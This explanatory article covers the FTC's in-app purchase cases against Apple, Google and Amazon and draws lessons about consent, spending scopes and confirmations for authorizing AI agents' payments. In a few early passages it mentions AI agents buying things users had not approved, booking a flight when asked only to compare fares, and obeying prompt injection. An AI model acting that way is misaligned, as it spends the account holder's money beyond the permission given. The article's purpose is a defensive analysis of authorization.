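# Accidental Voice and In-App Purchases and What They Imply for Authorizing AI Agents

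## What it takes to authorize a purchase

An unauthorized purchase is a charge to a card or account that its holder did not permit. Some are made by thieves with stolen card numbers, but others come from the holder's own device and login, so nothing looks wrong to the seller. Since 2011, children have run up bills in games on their parents' phones and tablets, and a television news item has reportedly set off voice assistants in viewers' homes. More recently, some AI agents (systems built on large language models that take actions for a user, such as placing orders) have bought things their users had not approved. Payment companies and AI developers are now deciding what a user must do and see before an agent may spend money, a decision much like the one app stores had to make about children.

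In all of these cases the *account holder* is the person whose card or account pays, whoever or whatever placed the order.

### A child presses "buy"

A child playing a free pet hotel game on a parent's tablet presses "buy" on a pile of coins. A prompt for the account password appears, with no explanation. The parent types it in and hands the tablet back. For the next 15 minutes, the child keeps pressing "buy", and each purchase is charged to the card on file without another prompt.

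The scene is invented, but it follows what the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged when it announced a settlement with Apple in January 2014. Individual charges generally ranged from 99 cents to $99.99. One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in an app called "Tap Pet Hotel".

*Authentication* checks who is acting, for example by password, PIN, fingerprint or voice. NIST's *Glossary*, a list of digital-identity terms from the US standards agency, defines it as proof that someone controls an "authenticator", such as a password, tied to the account. On the tablet, authentication worked because the right person typed the right password. A password shows only that somebody who knows it typed it, so it might prove less in a home where a child has watched a parent enter it. The glossary also lists *authentication intent*, which means requiring a deliberate step, such as pressing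 a button, so that malware cannot log in without the user's knowledge. This is closer to what matters for a purchase, but it shows only that the user meant to authenticate. It doesn't show that the parent meant to pay $4.99 for coins, let alone to do so a dozen times.

*Authorization* is the account holder's permission for a particular charge or a defined set of charges. Engineers often use the word in another sense, which NIST defines as "a decision to grant access", typically an automated one. In that sense, the store's server authorized every charge on the tablet, although the parent had permitted one at most. The parent may not have permitted even that one, because according to the FTC, Apple often showed the password box without explaining that entering the password would complete a purchase.

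*Consent* also depends on what the account holder understood when giving permission. The standard in the FTC's in-app cases is *express, informed consent*, which the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2014) with Google defines as an affirmative act of approval, given near a clear disclosure of the terms by someone who could also refuse. For a single charge, Google must disclose what the charge is for, how much it is and which account will pay. For future charges, it must disclose the scope of the permission, the account, and how to revoke or change the permission. It must also ask in a way "reasonably calculated to ensure" that the person answering is the account holder. Under the order, consent therefore requires authentication, but authentication alone is not enough. The coin purchases fail this standard from the first press, because the box on the tablet named neither an item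 nor a price.

### What a permission covers

People give permissions with limits, most of them unspoken. A parent who types a password for coins probably has in mind one pack, in this game, for a few dollars. The *spending scope* of a permission is the set of such limits: amount per item, total, merchant, product, number of purchases and expiry. The parent's scope might be "one purchase, up to $5, in this game, today". For future charges, the FTC order requires Google to disclose a scope that includes duration, devices and apps, but not a spending cap. Under the order's definition, an account holder could validly consent to a month of charges in one game with no upper limit.

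An *authorization window* is a period after one approval in which further charges need no new approval. Apple's lasted 15 minutes. Google at first required no password. It added a password prompt in 2012, but the FTC (2014) alleged that entering the password opened a 30-minute window with no limit on charges. A window is a scope that specifies only an expiry. It suits someone who wants to buy several things in a row, and the FTC did not object to windows themselves. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) explained that Apple could keep its 15-minute window if it told people what they were approving.

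A *confirmation* is a request for the account holder to approve a charge before it is made. In the US, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) sets a demanding standard for sellers who make an offer to a customer just after that customer has bought from somebody else. According to the text in Deceptive Design's *Section 4 of ROSCA*, the second seller must obtain the full account number from the customer, plus an additional affirmative action such as a click. Card details given to one merchant therefore do not count as permission for another to charge the card. Most stores ask for far less, and some ask only for certain purchases. *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes Amazon's rule from February 2013. Amazon asked for a password if a purchase cost more than $20, if it came within five minutes of another,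 or if the account holder had switched on parental controls. Entering the password once then often covered purchases for the next hour.

*Separate-channel approval* is confirmation on a device or account that the party placing the order does not control. For example, when a child presses "buy" on a tablet, a message with the item and price appears on the parent's phone in another room, where neither the child nor the game can press "approve". This is the only one of the four arrangements that depends on where the request appears. That matters for AI agents because an agent that operates a web browser can also press a confirmation button in that browser. Separate-channel approval does not stop a parent from approving a purchase without reading the message.

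### Four ways a charge goes wrong

**Another person uses the account.** A child might buy something on a parent's tablet, for example. Payment staff call this "friendly fraud", meaning unauthorized purchases by someone the account holder knows. In a 2012 email that the FTC quoted in its guidance to businesses, a Google product manager called it the lead cause of chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses after a dispute) and cited an internal estimate of close to 80%. "Fraud" is a harsh word for much of it. According to the FTC, some parents told Google that their children had not known they were spending real money. Authentication helps if the store repeats it often enough that a parent's password entry does not also cover a child's later purchases.

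**The device misreads an input.** A voice assistant mistakes a remark in conversation for an order, or someone touches a purchase button while picking up the phone. The account holder may be the person who spoke or pressed, in which case a voice match or fingerprint check would pass even though they didn't intend to buy anything. Only a confirmation that the account holder notices is likely to reveal the mistake.

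**An outsider triggers the order.** Web security has a well-studied version called cross-site request forgery. In NIST's example, a customer has a bank's website open in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email. If the site is vulnerable, the click can trigger a large transfer. The request reaches the bank through a session the customer opened, so the login is genuine even though the customer didn't order the transfer. The counterpart for AI agents is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text planted in a page or message and follows it as if it were an instruction.

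Sometimes a delegate exceeds its instructions. An office manager gives an assistant the company card to buy printer paper, and the assistant buys a printer. Someone asks an AI agent to compare flights, and it books one. In both cases, the account holder gave permission for something and chose who would act on it. The dispute is about what spending that permission covered and what the account holder's words meant, so checking identity again would not help. How payment law treats such a delegate is a separate question.

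Real cases can mix these. When a broadcast sets off a voice assistant, an outsider has triggered it and the assistant has misread what it heard. An agent that obeys an instruction planted by an outsider also exceeds its user's instructions. It still helps to separate them because a control aimed at one can be useless against another. For example, a store could require a fingerprint for every order, but an account holder who habitually presses the sensor whenever it lights up would still be charged for their own agent's mistaken purchases.

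### When billing without permission is unfair

The FTC brought the app-store cases under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The limits on the word "unfair" stand in section 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The Commission may call a practice unfair only if all three of these hold:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
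2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The test that later protected parents from charges in children's games followed a dispute over advertising to children. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed to ban much of that advertising on television. *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* (Ohlhausen, 2015), an essay by a serving FTC commissioner, recounts how the *Washington Post* called the agency a "National Nanny" and Congress cut off its funding, which briefly closed it. The Commission set out the three-part test in a 1980 policy statement, partly to repair relations with Congress, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1994. The Commission may still treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main basis for a finding.

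Substantial injury usually means financial loss. Under the FTC's 1980 statement, a small harm to a large number of people is enough, while emotional harm ordinarily is not, so charges of 99 cents could matter. Customers of a few companies may each have lost little, and many will not have complained. Ramirez and Brill argued that complaints typically reflect only a small fraction of the injury.

The second condition depends mostly on the word "reasonably". The FTC conceded in 1980 that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product before they buy it, but the law does not expect that of them. In Ramirez and Brill's view, parents could not reasonably avoid charges made during a 15-minute window that nobody had told them about, and a disclosure in Apple's terms and conditions did not count as telling them. An invoice sent afterwards does not fix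 this either, because the company has to inform people before the window opens.

The benefits weighed in the test are whatever consumers gain from the practice, such as faster purchases, though the commissioners in the Apple case disagreed about which benefits to count. The test does not consider a company's motives. A company can break the law without deceiving anyone or intending harm.

Section 45(n) doesn't mention express, informed consent, and Amazon argued in court that the FTC was holding it to a new legal standard. Courthouse News reported that Judge John Coughenour disagreed, holding that the phrase created no new standard and that the more appropriate question was whether the FTC had stated a claim under section 5. So the three-part test determines whether a billing practice is illegal, and express, informed consent describes what a company can do to keep its billing legal.

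### Refunds and chargebacks

An account holder who finds an unwanted charge can ask the seller or the app store for a *refund*, or dispute the payment with the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the dispute, it reverses the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. *What Is a Chargeback* traces the procedure to the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974. For credit cards, federal law limits the customer's responsibility for unauthorized charges to $50, according to the consumer guide *Fair Credit Billing*. The customer must dispute the charge in writing, and the creditor must receive the notice within 60 days after the first bill with the error went out, according to a guide from Offutt Air Force Base. The limit applies only if the charge was "unauthorized", and a store may deny that it was when somebody typed the correct password. The FTC's order with Google avoided some of that argument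 by granting refunds for a minor's charges that were "accidental or not authorized". Both remedies come after the money has gone and depend on the account holder noticing the charge. In the Amazon case, according to an FTC staff summary, the court concluded that many customers probably never knew they had made an in-app purchase, and it counted the hours others spent pursuing refunds as a further injury.

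### Five questions for each case

The cases involve different devices and different laws, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. *Who acted?* It may be the account holder, a relative, a stranger or a piece of software. On the tablet the parent typed once and the child pressed many times.
2. *What counted as approval?* The seller's system has a rule for this, whatever the account holder believes. The rule may accept a password, a spoken word, a single press, or merely a card left on file.
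3. *What did the approval cover?* The answer is a spending scope, and often there are two of them, the one the account holder had in mind and the one the system applied.
4. *What did the seller or device show the account holder?* Only what appeared before the charge helps here. An emailed receipt can prompt a refund request, but it cannot inform a decision already made.
5. *Who bore the loss?* The account holder usually pays first. Whether the cost then moves to the store, the app's developer or the bank depends on refund policies and payment law, and on whether anyone complains. Apple kept 30% of each in-app charge, by Ramirez and Brill's account, so an unwanted purchase that nobody disputed was revenue.

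## Apple and Google: one password, then a window of unlimited charges

Apple's 15-minute window is older than in-app purchases. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told staff in a January 2014 memo that the window had existed since the App Store opened in 2008 and was meant to make the store easy to use. 9to5Mac's *Apple settles with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission over App Store in-app-purchases* reprints the memo in full. In 2008, entering a password to buy one app let someone buy only more items from the store during the next 15 minutes, and a parent would usually do that before handing the device to a child. After Apple added in-app purchases in 2009, the same window also covered anything a game had for sale, when the child was likely to be holding the device.

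Cook pointed out that parents had been able to turn off in-app purchases from the start. But the setting was only useful to parents who knew such purchases existed, and until spring 2013 a game's App Store page did not mention them.

### Apple's password box

The complaint and the commissioners' statements in the FTC's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014) describe the steps of a purchase. Until March 2011, a typical one went like this:

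1. A parent finds a free game and presses a button marked "FREE". The button changes to "INSTALL", and the parent presses it again.
2. A box asks for the password to the parent's iTunes account. It contains nothing about charges inside the game.
3. The game installs, and Apple stores the password for 15 minutes.
4. The child opens the game and presses a button to get, say, treats for a pet. A popup shows the item and its price. The child presses "Buy", and Apple charges the parent's account.

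Apple treated a parent's approval of a free game as approval of everything the child bought in it over the next 15 minutes. It did not ask for the password again in that time, regardless of the number or size of the charges. One consumer told Apple that her niece had spent $113.46 in "Racing Penguin, Flying Free", a game rated suitable for four-year-olds. The niece did not know the password, but she could make purchases without it during the 15-minute window.

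In March 2011, Apple began to ask for the password again before the first in-app charge. The child still saw a popup with the item and price first, and pressed "Buy" to clear it. The password box appeared next, and it was the same box that Apple used for installing apps. The child handed the tablet to a parent, who typed the password, and Apple billed the charge and opened a new 15-minute window. An adult was now involved, but the password box didn't show the item or price, so the parent didn't know what the charge was for or how much it was unless the child explained.

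In September 2013, Apple swapped the two screens on devices with its newest operating system, so that the password box came before the popup with the price. A parent would now see the price before anyone pressed "Buy" only if they kept the tablet after typing the password. If they handed it straight back, the child could finish the purchase alone. Neither screen mentioned the window of unlimited charges, before or after the change.

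The games made it harder for a child to tell what cost money. "Dragon Story", also rated for ages four and up, showed players a message that a dragon was hungry and linked to a screen headed "Stock Up!", which offered gold next to coins and food. Gold cost real money, up to $99.99 for 2,900 pieces, while players could get coins and food only with the game's own currencies. "Tiny Zoo Friends" scored each player's zoo in pretend dollars and priced its "bucks" in real ones. So even the popup with the price, the one informative screen in the sequence, may have meant little to the child who usually saw it.

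### Google's popup

Google initially required less authorization than Apple. When it introduced in-app charges in March 2011, a popup showed the item and the amount, and a child could clear it by pressing "CONTINUE". In many cases Google then billed the account without asking for anything else, according to Ad Law Access' *Google to Refund at Least $19 Million Over Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2014). Prices ran from 99 cents to $200. The popup disclosed roughly what a buyer needs to know about a single charge, but Google didn't check who was pressing the button.

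The password prompt that Google added in mid- to late 2012 had the opposite fault. According to FTC guidance to businesses, it asked the account holder to type a password and click "CONFIRM" but never mentioned a charge. Entering the password also opened the 30-minute window of unlimited charges. The press had already covered the problem of children's purchases on iPhones and iPads in late 2010 and early 2011. Google's arrangement was nonetheless about the same as the one Apple had been using for more than a year, with a window twice as long.

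Google's staff knew that children were making these purchases. Besides the email about chargebacks, the FTC quoted an internal message about the high number of canceled in-app orders, which attributed many of them to children who take a phone and buy "lots of food for virtual fish". The FTC (2014) also alleged that Google's practice was to send parents who wanted refunds to the app's developer first.

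### Complaints and refunds

Apple had received more than 10,000 complaints about purchases in children's apps by March 2011, according to FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen. The total later reached at least tens of thousands. One reviewer complained of $534 in "Dragon Story" charges over two days, and a seven-year-old spent $500 in "Tiny Zoo Friends" in an afternoon. The parent whose daughter spent $2,600 in "Tap Pet Hotel" found out from her credit card company. Only 26 purchases at Apple's top price of $99.99 would reach that sum, and there was no limit on the number of purchases or their total.

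Apple's stated policy was that all App Store transactions were final. It refunded many customers who complained, but the FTC alleged that the process was cumbersome and did not make clear whether parents could get refunds for their children's purchases.

The Apple settlement, which the FTC announced in January 2014 and made final in March, required at least $32.5 million in refunds. Google agreed in September 2014 to refund at least $19 million. Neither company admitted the allegations. If a company refunded less than its minimum within 12 months, it had to pay the difference to the FTC, so it couldn't keep any of that minimum by making refunds difficult.

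The refund rules also favored the account holder. A parent only had to indicate that a minor had made the charge and that it was accidental or unauthorized. Apple could refuse only if it had "sufficient credible evidence" of fraud. Otherwise, it had to pay within 14 days or once it had finished a fraud investigation, whichever came later. The FTC's order with Google used the same test, with 10 days for most refunds and 30 for a check. Each company also had to email everyone who had ever made an in-app purchase and explain how to claim. As a concession, Apple could assume that half of all its in-app refunds were for children's unauthorized charges when it added up its total, rather than sort them one by one.

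These refund terms lasted a year, but the rules on consent last much longer. Apple's order runs until at least March 25, 2034, and each violation could cost up to $16,000 at the penalty rates of the time. The settlements made the stores cover past losses, but relied mainly on better disclosure to protect later buyers. A parent who gave informed consent to a window in 2016 and regretted the charges had no claim under the refund terms.

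### What the orders left in place

Apple's order, like Google's, allows the company to ask once for permission to bill future charges. It does not ban the 15-minute window or require a password for each purchase, as Ohlhausen noted in a footnote to her statement. This is easy to miss in press coverage that presented the case as a victory over the window.

A lawful prompt for such a permission might read: "Entering your password approves this $4.99 purchase and any others in this game for 15 minutes. You can change this in Settings." (This wording is invented, since the order let Apple write its own.) If the parent then types the password, Apple has consent for everything the child buys in the window, and the child can still spend hundreds of dollars. The order protects parents against a window they do not know about, but leaves them to judge whether 15 minutes of unlimited spending is a good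 idea.

Apple has to obtain consent to future charges only once per mobile device, so a parent might read the explanation when setting up a new tablet and never see it again. But Apple must let the account holder withdraw consent at any time and must provide an immediate way to do it on the device. That helps a parent who remembers giving permission or notices a charge.

Google's order is looser in two ways. Google may ask for consent for a whole account rather than for each device, but it must then explain the terms before the first charge on each device. The consent requirement also does not apply where Google does not control the screen where the user incurs the charge.

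With iOS 7.1 in March 2014, Apple began telling people who made an in-app purchase that they could keep buying for 15 minutes without a password. It also pointed them to the setting that controlled this.

### The commissioners' dispute over costs and benefits

The FTC approved the Apple settlement 3 to 1. Joshua Wright, an economist and law professor, dissented. He accepted that some parents had lost money, but argued that they were a tiny share of Apple's customers and that the FTC had not shown that a different design would leave customers better off overall. His figures depend heavily on the denominator used.

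Apple announced its 50 billionth app download in May 2013. Wright calculated that even 200,000 complaints would be four per million downloads. He also supposed that unauthorized purchases had totaled $325 million, ten times the settlement, and compared this with Apple's sales over five years. That amount was 4.6% of App Store sales, about 0.08% of iPhone, iPad and iPod sales, and about 0.06% of Apple's total sales.

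He then asked how much an extra explanation could cost other customers before it did more harm than good. He took 0.08% as the share of customers whom the explanation would help, and assumed that each of them would otherwise spend half an hour getting a refund, worth $11.95 at average US earnings. If *Y* is the cost of the explanation to everyone else, per transaction, the two sides balance when

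0.0008 × $11.95 = 0.9992 × *Y*

which gives a *Y* of just under one cent. If the explanation annoys or delays an ordinary customer by more than a cent's worth per transaction, it is a net loss.

The one-cent break-even cost, which makes adding anything to the screen seem unjustified, depends on using device sales. The purchases happened in the App Store, and putting the 4.6% figure for App Store sales into the same formula raises the break-even cost to about 58 cents. A sentence on a screen the customer is already looking at is unlikely to cost anyone that much. The $11.95 figure is also weak, because it is right only if every parent notices the charge and gets all the money back. A parent who overlooks a $20 charge on a card statement loses $20. Wright stated his assumptions openly and used the calculation to argue for further study, not as proof that Apple's design was best.

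Ohlhausen objected that he was weighing the wrong benefits. The FTC had challenged Apple's failure to tell parents about the window, not the window itself, the iPad or the App Store, so in her view only the benefits of not telling parents counted. Counting broader benefits, she wrote in her statement, would compare injury "oranges" from one practice with the benefits of the whole "Apple" ecosystem.

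Ohlhausen developed the argument in her 2015 essay, using the International Harvester case that gave the essay its title. The company had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors, some of which could spray burning fuel if the driver opened a hot tank. Twelve people were known to have been injured, and the company knew of the danger for 17 years before it notified its customers directly. Ohlhausen recounts that the FTC compared the injuries with the benefit of leaving out the warning, found no benefit to match them, and called the practice unfair. If it had compared them with all the good that 1.3 million tractors do, 12 injuries might have looked negligible. She also warned that Wright's method could lead the FTC to target smaller companies, because a business with enormous sales could do a great deal of harm before the harm looked large relative to its sales.

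Wright (2014), in *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection*, had already answered the comparison with tractors. A fuel tank that sprays fire is a hidden defect, so disclosing it is useful and doesn't make the tractor worse. But the screens a phone shows are part of the product. How often a phone interrupts its owner, and with what, affects how pleasant it is to use, and so how many phones Apple sells. For the same reason, he thought it was wrong to look at in-app purchases by themselves.

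Wright is correct that prompts inconvenience customers, and his argument would be a serious one against an order that required a password for every purchase. But this order let Apple keep the window, and with it the benefit of fewer password prompts. The disclosure added only a few words to an existing prompt, a burden that Ramirez and her colleague Julie Brill called "de minimis", meaning too small to matter. Neither side measured that burden. FTC staff did not survey how customers react to different disclosures, and Wright had no evidence that a longer prompt puts buyers off. The closest evidence is Cook's remark in his memo that the settlement "does not require us to do anything we weren't already going to do". Cook had reason to play the settlement down to his staff, but if Apple was already planning to tell parents, it presumably did not expect this to ruin the product.

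The commissioners also disagreed about whether parents could have avoided the charges. Wright conceded that a parent might have had no reasonable way to avoid them under the earliest version, in which the password for installing a game also opened the window. He argued that after March 2011, a parent who typed a password at a child's request was on notice that something was being bought. Apple's terms explained the window, receipts arrived by email, and a setting let parents require the password every time. He added that banking and shopping apps also allow several transactions after one login, which nobody calls unfair.

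This argument has some force for the first charge, since a child who comes back from a free game needing the iTunes password ought to make a parent curious. It is much weaker for the charges that follow, because typing a password once doesn't suggest that the next 20 purchases won't need it. The comparison with a bank also fails for these later charges, because the person who logs in to a banking app normally keeps using it, while a parent logs in to a child's game and then hands the device back.

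The commissioners also disagreed about whether Apple would have fixed the problem by itself. Wright thought a company that depends on satisfied customers had "more than enough incentive" to disclose. Ramirez and Brill replied that customers can't punish a company for something they don't know about, and that phone contracts of around two years made it expensive to leave. They noted that Apple had left the password box unexplained for more than two and a half years after March 2011, while complaints continued.

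Wright took no part in the 4-to-0 Google vote, so the disagreement did not come up again there. Because both companies settled, no judge decided who was right.

### What 37,000 claims can measure

Figures in Cook's memo seem to support Wright. In 2013, before the FTC case, Apple settled a class action brought by parents. It emailed 28 million App Store customers, everyone who had made an in-app purchase in a game designed for kids, and mailed postcards when emails bounced. It received 37,000 claims, a rate of 0.13%. An earlier report, 9to5Mac's *Apple settles in-app purchasing class action*, put the number of people to be notified at 23 million, which would make the rate 0.16%.

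This rate counts only people who received the notice, read it, realized that it applied to them, and thought the claim worth making. Each condition excludes some customers who lost money because their children bought something without permission.

The payments on offer gave many of them little reason to file a claim. Under the terms in Engadget's *Apple notifies iTunes users of In App Purchase settlement* (2013), a parent whose child had spent less than $30 was eligible for a $5 store credit, and cash refunds were for larger amounts. Someone who had lost $4.99 a year earlier would have to find the charge and fill in a form to get that credit. Courthouse News reported that claimants also had to attest that they had not authorized the charges and had not already received a refund. The 37,000 therefore exclude parents who had already been refunded, although their children's purchases were just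 as unauthorized. They also exclude parents who never noticed the charges.

One error could make the rate too high. A parent who agreed to a purchase and later regretted it could have filed a claim, and a claim form cannot show what the parent intended two years earlier. But the 28 million includes many adults who bought things in these games for themselves, or for a child who had asked first. They do not belong in the denominator if the question is how often a *child's* purchase was unauthorized, so including them is another reason the rate is too low.

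Nobody knows what share of eligible parents filed claims, so the true rate of affected accounts could be far above 0.13% without contradicting anything in the memo. For illustration, if one in ten filed, 370,000 accounts were affected, or 1.3% of those notified. If one in fifty filed, 1.85 million were affected, or 6.6%. Wright's figure of four complaints per million downloads has the same weakness.

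The claim rate is better evidence about the remedy than about how many people lost money. Apple offered refunds by email after the fact, but customers had to complete a form to recover small sums, and very few did. The rate alone doesn't show whether few people had lost anything or whether refunds of this kind reach few of those who have.

The number of claims also doesn't measure how much money was involved, because one claim might be for $35 and another for $2,600. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple's kiddie app deal stirs controversy at the FTC*, divided the $32.5 million minimum by the 37,000 claimants and got roughly $880 each. That figure helps show how much more the FTC demanded than the claims alone might suggest, but it is not an average loss, because the FTC's refunds were open to every affected account holder, including those who had ignored the first email.

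Cook complained that the FTC was suing over a matter that a federal judge had already treated as settled, and said this "smacked of double jeopardy". But the class action dealt with past charges, and the FTC also wanted an enforceable rule about future ones. In the Amazon case, a court later rejected the argument that refunds are a defence.

### Family approval controls

Both stores now let account holders require verification for every purchase. On an iPhone or iPad, they can require the password each time instead of allowing a 15-minute gap, and if Face ID or Touch ID is turned on for purchases, each one needs a face or fingerprint. Google Play offers verification for every purchase or only every 30 minutes, and always requires it for in-app purchases in apps aimed at children 12 and under.

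Checking every purchase would have stopped the niece in "Racing Penguin", but it wouldn't stop a child who knows the password or whose fingerprint is registered on the family tablet. It also depends on a parent coming to the device, often while an impatient child is holding it.

Ask to Buy, which Apple introduced with Family Sharing in September 2014, moves the decision to another device. When a child in the family group tries to buy something, the family organizer, or another adult who can approve purchases, gets a notification on their own device, sees the item and its price, and approves or declines. Apple charges nothing until someone approves. Ask to Buy is on by default for children under 13, and parents can turn it on for anyone under 18. It covers free downloads as well as purchases, but not apps the family has already bought or app updates.

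This is separate-channel approval. The adult who can approve the charge now also sees the price, whereas Apple's old sequence split those roles. It also removes the window of unlimited charges, because each request needs its own approval. The drawback is that purchases take longer, and a parent whose child plays a lot may get many notifications.

Google's version, purchase approvals, lets the manager of a family group choose what needs permission: all content, paid content only, in-app purchases only, or nothing. The parent can answer the request on their own phone or type a password on the child's device. Typing the password is convenient when they are in the same room, but it removes the separate channel for approval and lets the child watch someone type the password. Purchase approvals apply only to payments made through Google Play's billing system, so the parent gets no request if a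 game takes a card number on its own website.

All of these controls depend on how the accounts are set up. Ask to Buy protects a child who has their own account, with the correct age, in a family group. When a four-year-old plays on a parent's tablet under the parent's account, the store cannot distinguish the child from the parent. Most of the complaints the FTC described involved this situation.

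### State laws on minors' app purchases

Several US states have tried to make parental approval compulsory. Utah was first, with its App Store Accountability Act of March 2025. The act requires app stores to establish the age category of each account holder, link a minor's account to a parent's, and obtain the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app, buys one, or makes an in-app purchase. After a clear disclosure, a verified adult must choose whether to grant or decline consent. This is close to the FTC's definition of express, informed consent, but the act also covers free downloads, and it requires stores to find out which account holders are children, something the FTC never required of Apple or Google.

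Texas passed a similar law, Senate Bill 2420, two months later. It goes further than the FTC's orders because the store must get consent for each download or purchase. A Texas parent could not approve a 15-minute window of purchases for a teenager, even if the store explained the terms clearly. The same rule applies whatever the minor's age or the price, whether a 17-year-old is downloading a free news app or a seven-year-old is buying $99.99 of gold in a game.

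Because of that breadth, a federal judge in Austin issued a preliminary injunction against the law in December 2025, about a week before it was due to take effect. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment, and compared it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter, and again before the minor could buy a book. Texas appealed. The objection was mainly to restricting access to speech, so it would not obviously apply to a narrower law that required a parent's consent only before charging the parent's card.

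Utah's legislature originally gave app stores until May 2026 to comply and allowed parents to sue from the end of that year. Louisiana passed its own version in June 2025, to take effect on July 1, 2026. Lawsuits and amendments can shift these dates, so a national store has to check each state's current law before deciding what a 16-year-old there may buy alone.

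## Amazon's app store: price thresholds and a court ruling

Amazon began billing for in-app purchases in November 2011 without requiring a password, eight months after Apple had started requiring one before a game's first charge. Over the next two and a half years, Amazon added password requirements for some purchases, but for most of that time a child could still spend large sums without a parent's permission. The FTC sued in July 2014. Apple had settled and Google soon would, but Amazon refused, so a federal judge had to decide whether its billing was unfair.

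### Amazon's changing password rules

Customers had to link their device to an Amazon account, usually one with a credit card on file, before they could install apps. To get a free game, a parent pressed a button marked "FREE" and then another marked "Get App", according to the FTC's guidance to businesses. Anyone holding the tablet could then buy things in the game for between 99 cents and $99.99, unless the account holder had turned on parental controls. In "Ice Age Village", players could spend "coins" and "acorns" without paying real money, but a similar-looking screen sold more of them for up to $99.99. When it announced its lawsuit, the FTC (2014) cited a mother whose daughter had run up $358.42 in charges. Other parents said that children too young to read had bought things by pressing buttons at random.

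Amazon's staff noticed the problem within weeks. A project manager wrote that "parents are excluded from the buying process for these apps". By December 2011, Aaron Rubenson of Amazon had described the number of complaints as "near house on fire" and listed "accidental purchasing by kids" as one of two issues the company needed to solve. Techdirt's *Redaction Failure In FTC/Amazon Decision Inadvertently Allows Public To See Stuff* quotes his remarks from the judge's later order.

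In March 2012, Amazon began requiring a password for any single charge above $20. An employee observed that it was "much easier to get upset" about a child's $99 purchase without a password than about a $20 one. That is probably true, and the rule did stop a child from buying the most expensive item in a game with one press, but it didn't stop a child from buying a lot of cheaper items. In July 2012, employees were again calling the complaints a "house on fire" in internal emails, and in August the FTC told Amazon that it was investigating.

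In February 2013, Amazon added its rule about purchases within five minutes of each other. In May, it began requiring a password for the first in-app purchase on a Kindle Fire, Amazon's tablet, according to a law firm's account of the ruling, Davis+Gilbert's *Amazon Found Liable For Billing Parents For Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges* (2016). The FTC alleged that Amazon, like Apple, did not disclose that entering a password often allowed further purchases without one for between 15 minutes and an hour.

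Customers would have struggled to predict when the password box would appear, because it could depend on the price, the time since the last purchase, the account's settings and the model of tablet. A parent who had seen the box once might easily have concluded that Amazon always required a password.

On June 3, 2014, Amazon began asking customers, before their first in-app purchase, whether they wanted to require a password for every later purchase or allow later purchases without one. Those who chose the password were then prompted to set parental controls, according to the law firm Proskauer (2016). ArentFox Schiff's *Amazon Fights Injunction in FTC Action Over In-App Billing Practices* recounts that Amazon told the court its earlier system had already been legal and that it had made the change voluntarily, to provide the "informed consent" that Apple's settlement required.

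Account holders could see from the new prompt what they were agreeing to, but it didn't limit their spending. Anyone who chose to go without a password was permitting any number of later charges, of any size. That permission was broader than Apple's 15-minute window, though the account holder at least knew about it.

The prompt also appeared only on newer devices. First-generation Kindle tablets no longer received software updates, so a child using one could still buy items for less than $1 without a password.

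### Ten charges of $19.99

Suppose a game sells a chest of gems for $19.99. Under the March 2012 rule, Amazon asks for a password only when a single charge is above $20, so a child can buy ten chests without a prompt:

10 × $19.99 = $199.90

Two items at $99.99 would cost almost the same, and each would need a password.

A lower threshold does not fix this, because it limits the size of each charge but not the number of charges. If Amazon required a password only for purchases above $5, the child could still buy ten items at $4.99 for $49.90, or forty for $199.60, without one. On the old Kindles, where the threshold was about $1, a hundred purchases at 99 cents would come to $99.

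The five-minute rule was meant to catch repeated purchases. Amazon asks for a password if the child buys a second chest two minutes after the first, but never asks if the child plays for six minutes between purchases. Ten purchases with nine six-minute gaps between them take 54 minutes and total the same $199.90. The child needn't be trying to avoid the rule, since a chest of gems might last six minutes.

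With a cap on total spending, the store instead keeps a running sum and asks for authorization when the next purchase would exceed the cap. The table compares Amazon's two rules with a hypothetical cap of $25 a day.

| What the child tries to buy | Password above $20 | Password above $20 or within five minutes | Password once the day's total would pass $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at $99.99 | Prompt before the purchase | Prompt before the purchase | Prompt before the purchase |
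| Ten items at $19.99, one minute apart | No prompt, $199.90 spent | Prompt before the second item | Prompt before the second item |
| Ten items at $19.99, six minutes apart | No prompt, $199.90 spent | No prompt, $199.90 spent | Prompt before the second item |
| Twenty items at 99 cents, six minutes apart | No prompt, $19.80 spent | No prompt, $19.80 spent | No prompt, $19.80 spent |

With the cap, the child can spend at most $25 in a day before Amazon asks for approval, whatever prices the developer sets and however far apart the purchases are. The cap has to cover the whole account, or the child could spend another $25 by switching to another game. It also needs a sensible period, because a cap of $25 a day still allows $750 over 30 days. And if Amazon chose the cap without telling anyone, no account holder would have approved the first $25 in charges.

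Another option is to ask for a password more often in apps where children are the likely buyers. When the FTC's data analyst added up Amazon's charges, she counted only those in a group of "High-Risk" apps that excluded casino games. A store that required a password for every purchase in a similar group of apps would stop a child from buying even the first chest of gems, without interrupting adults buying in other apps. But the store would have to classify each game correctly, and adults who play children's games would get a lot of prompts.

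Amazon's authorization window could remove the only limits on a child's spending. Before anyone typed a password, a child who bought a $19.99 chest every six minutes could spend about $200 an hour. If the child then tried to buy two chests in quick succession, a parent might type the password to approve the second, thinking it covered only that purchase. By the FTC's account, the child could often make unlimited charges for up to an hour afterwards. Ten items at $99.99, for example, would cost $999.90.

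### Refunds and unnoticed charges

Judge John Coughenour ruled in April 2016 that Amazon had broken the law. He ruled by summary judgment because he saw no factual dispute that needed a trial. He applied the three-part unfairness test, beginning with whether customers had suffered substantial injury.

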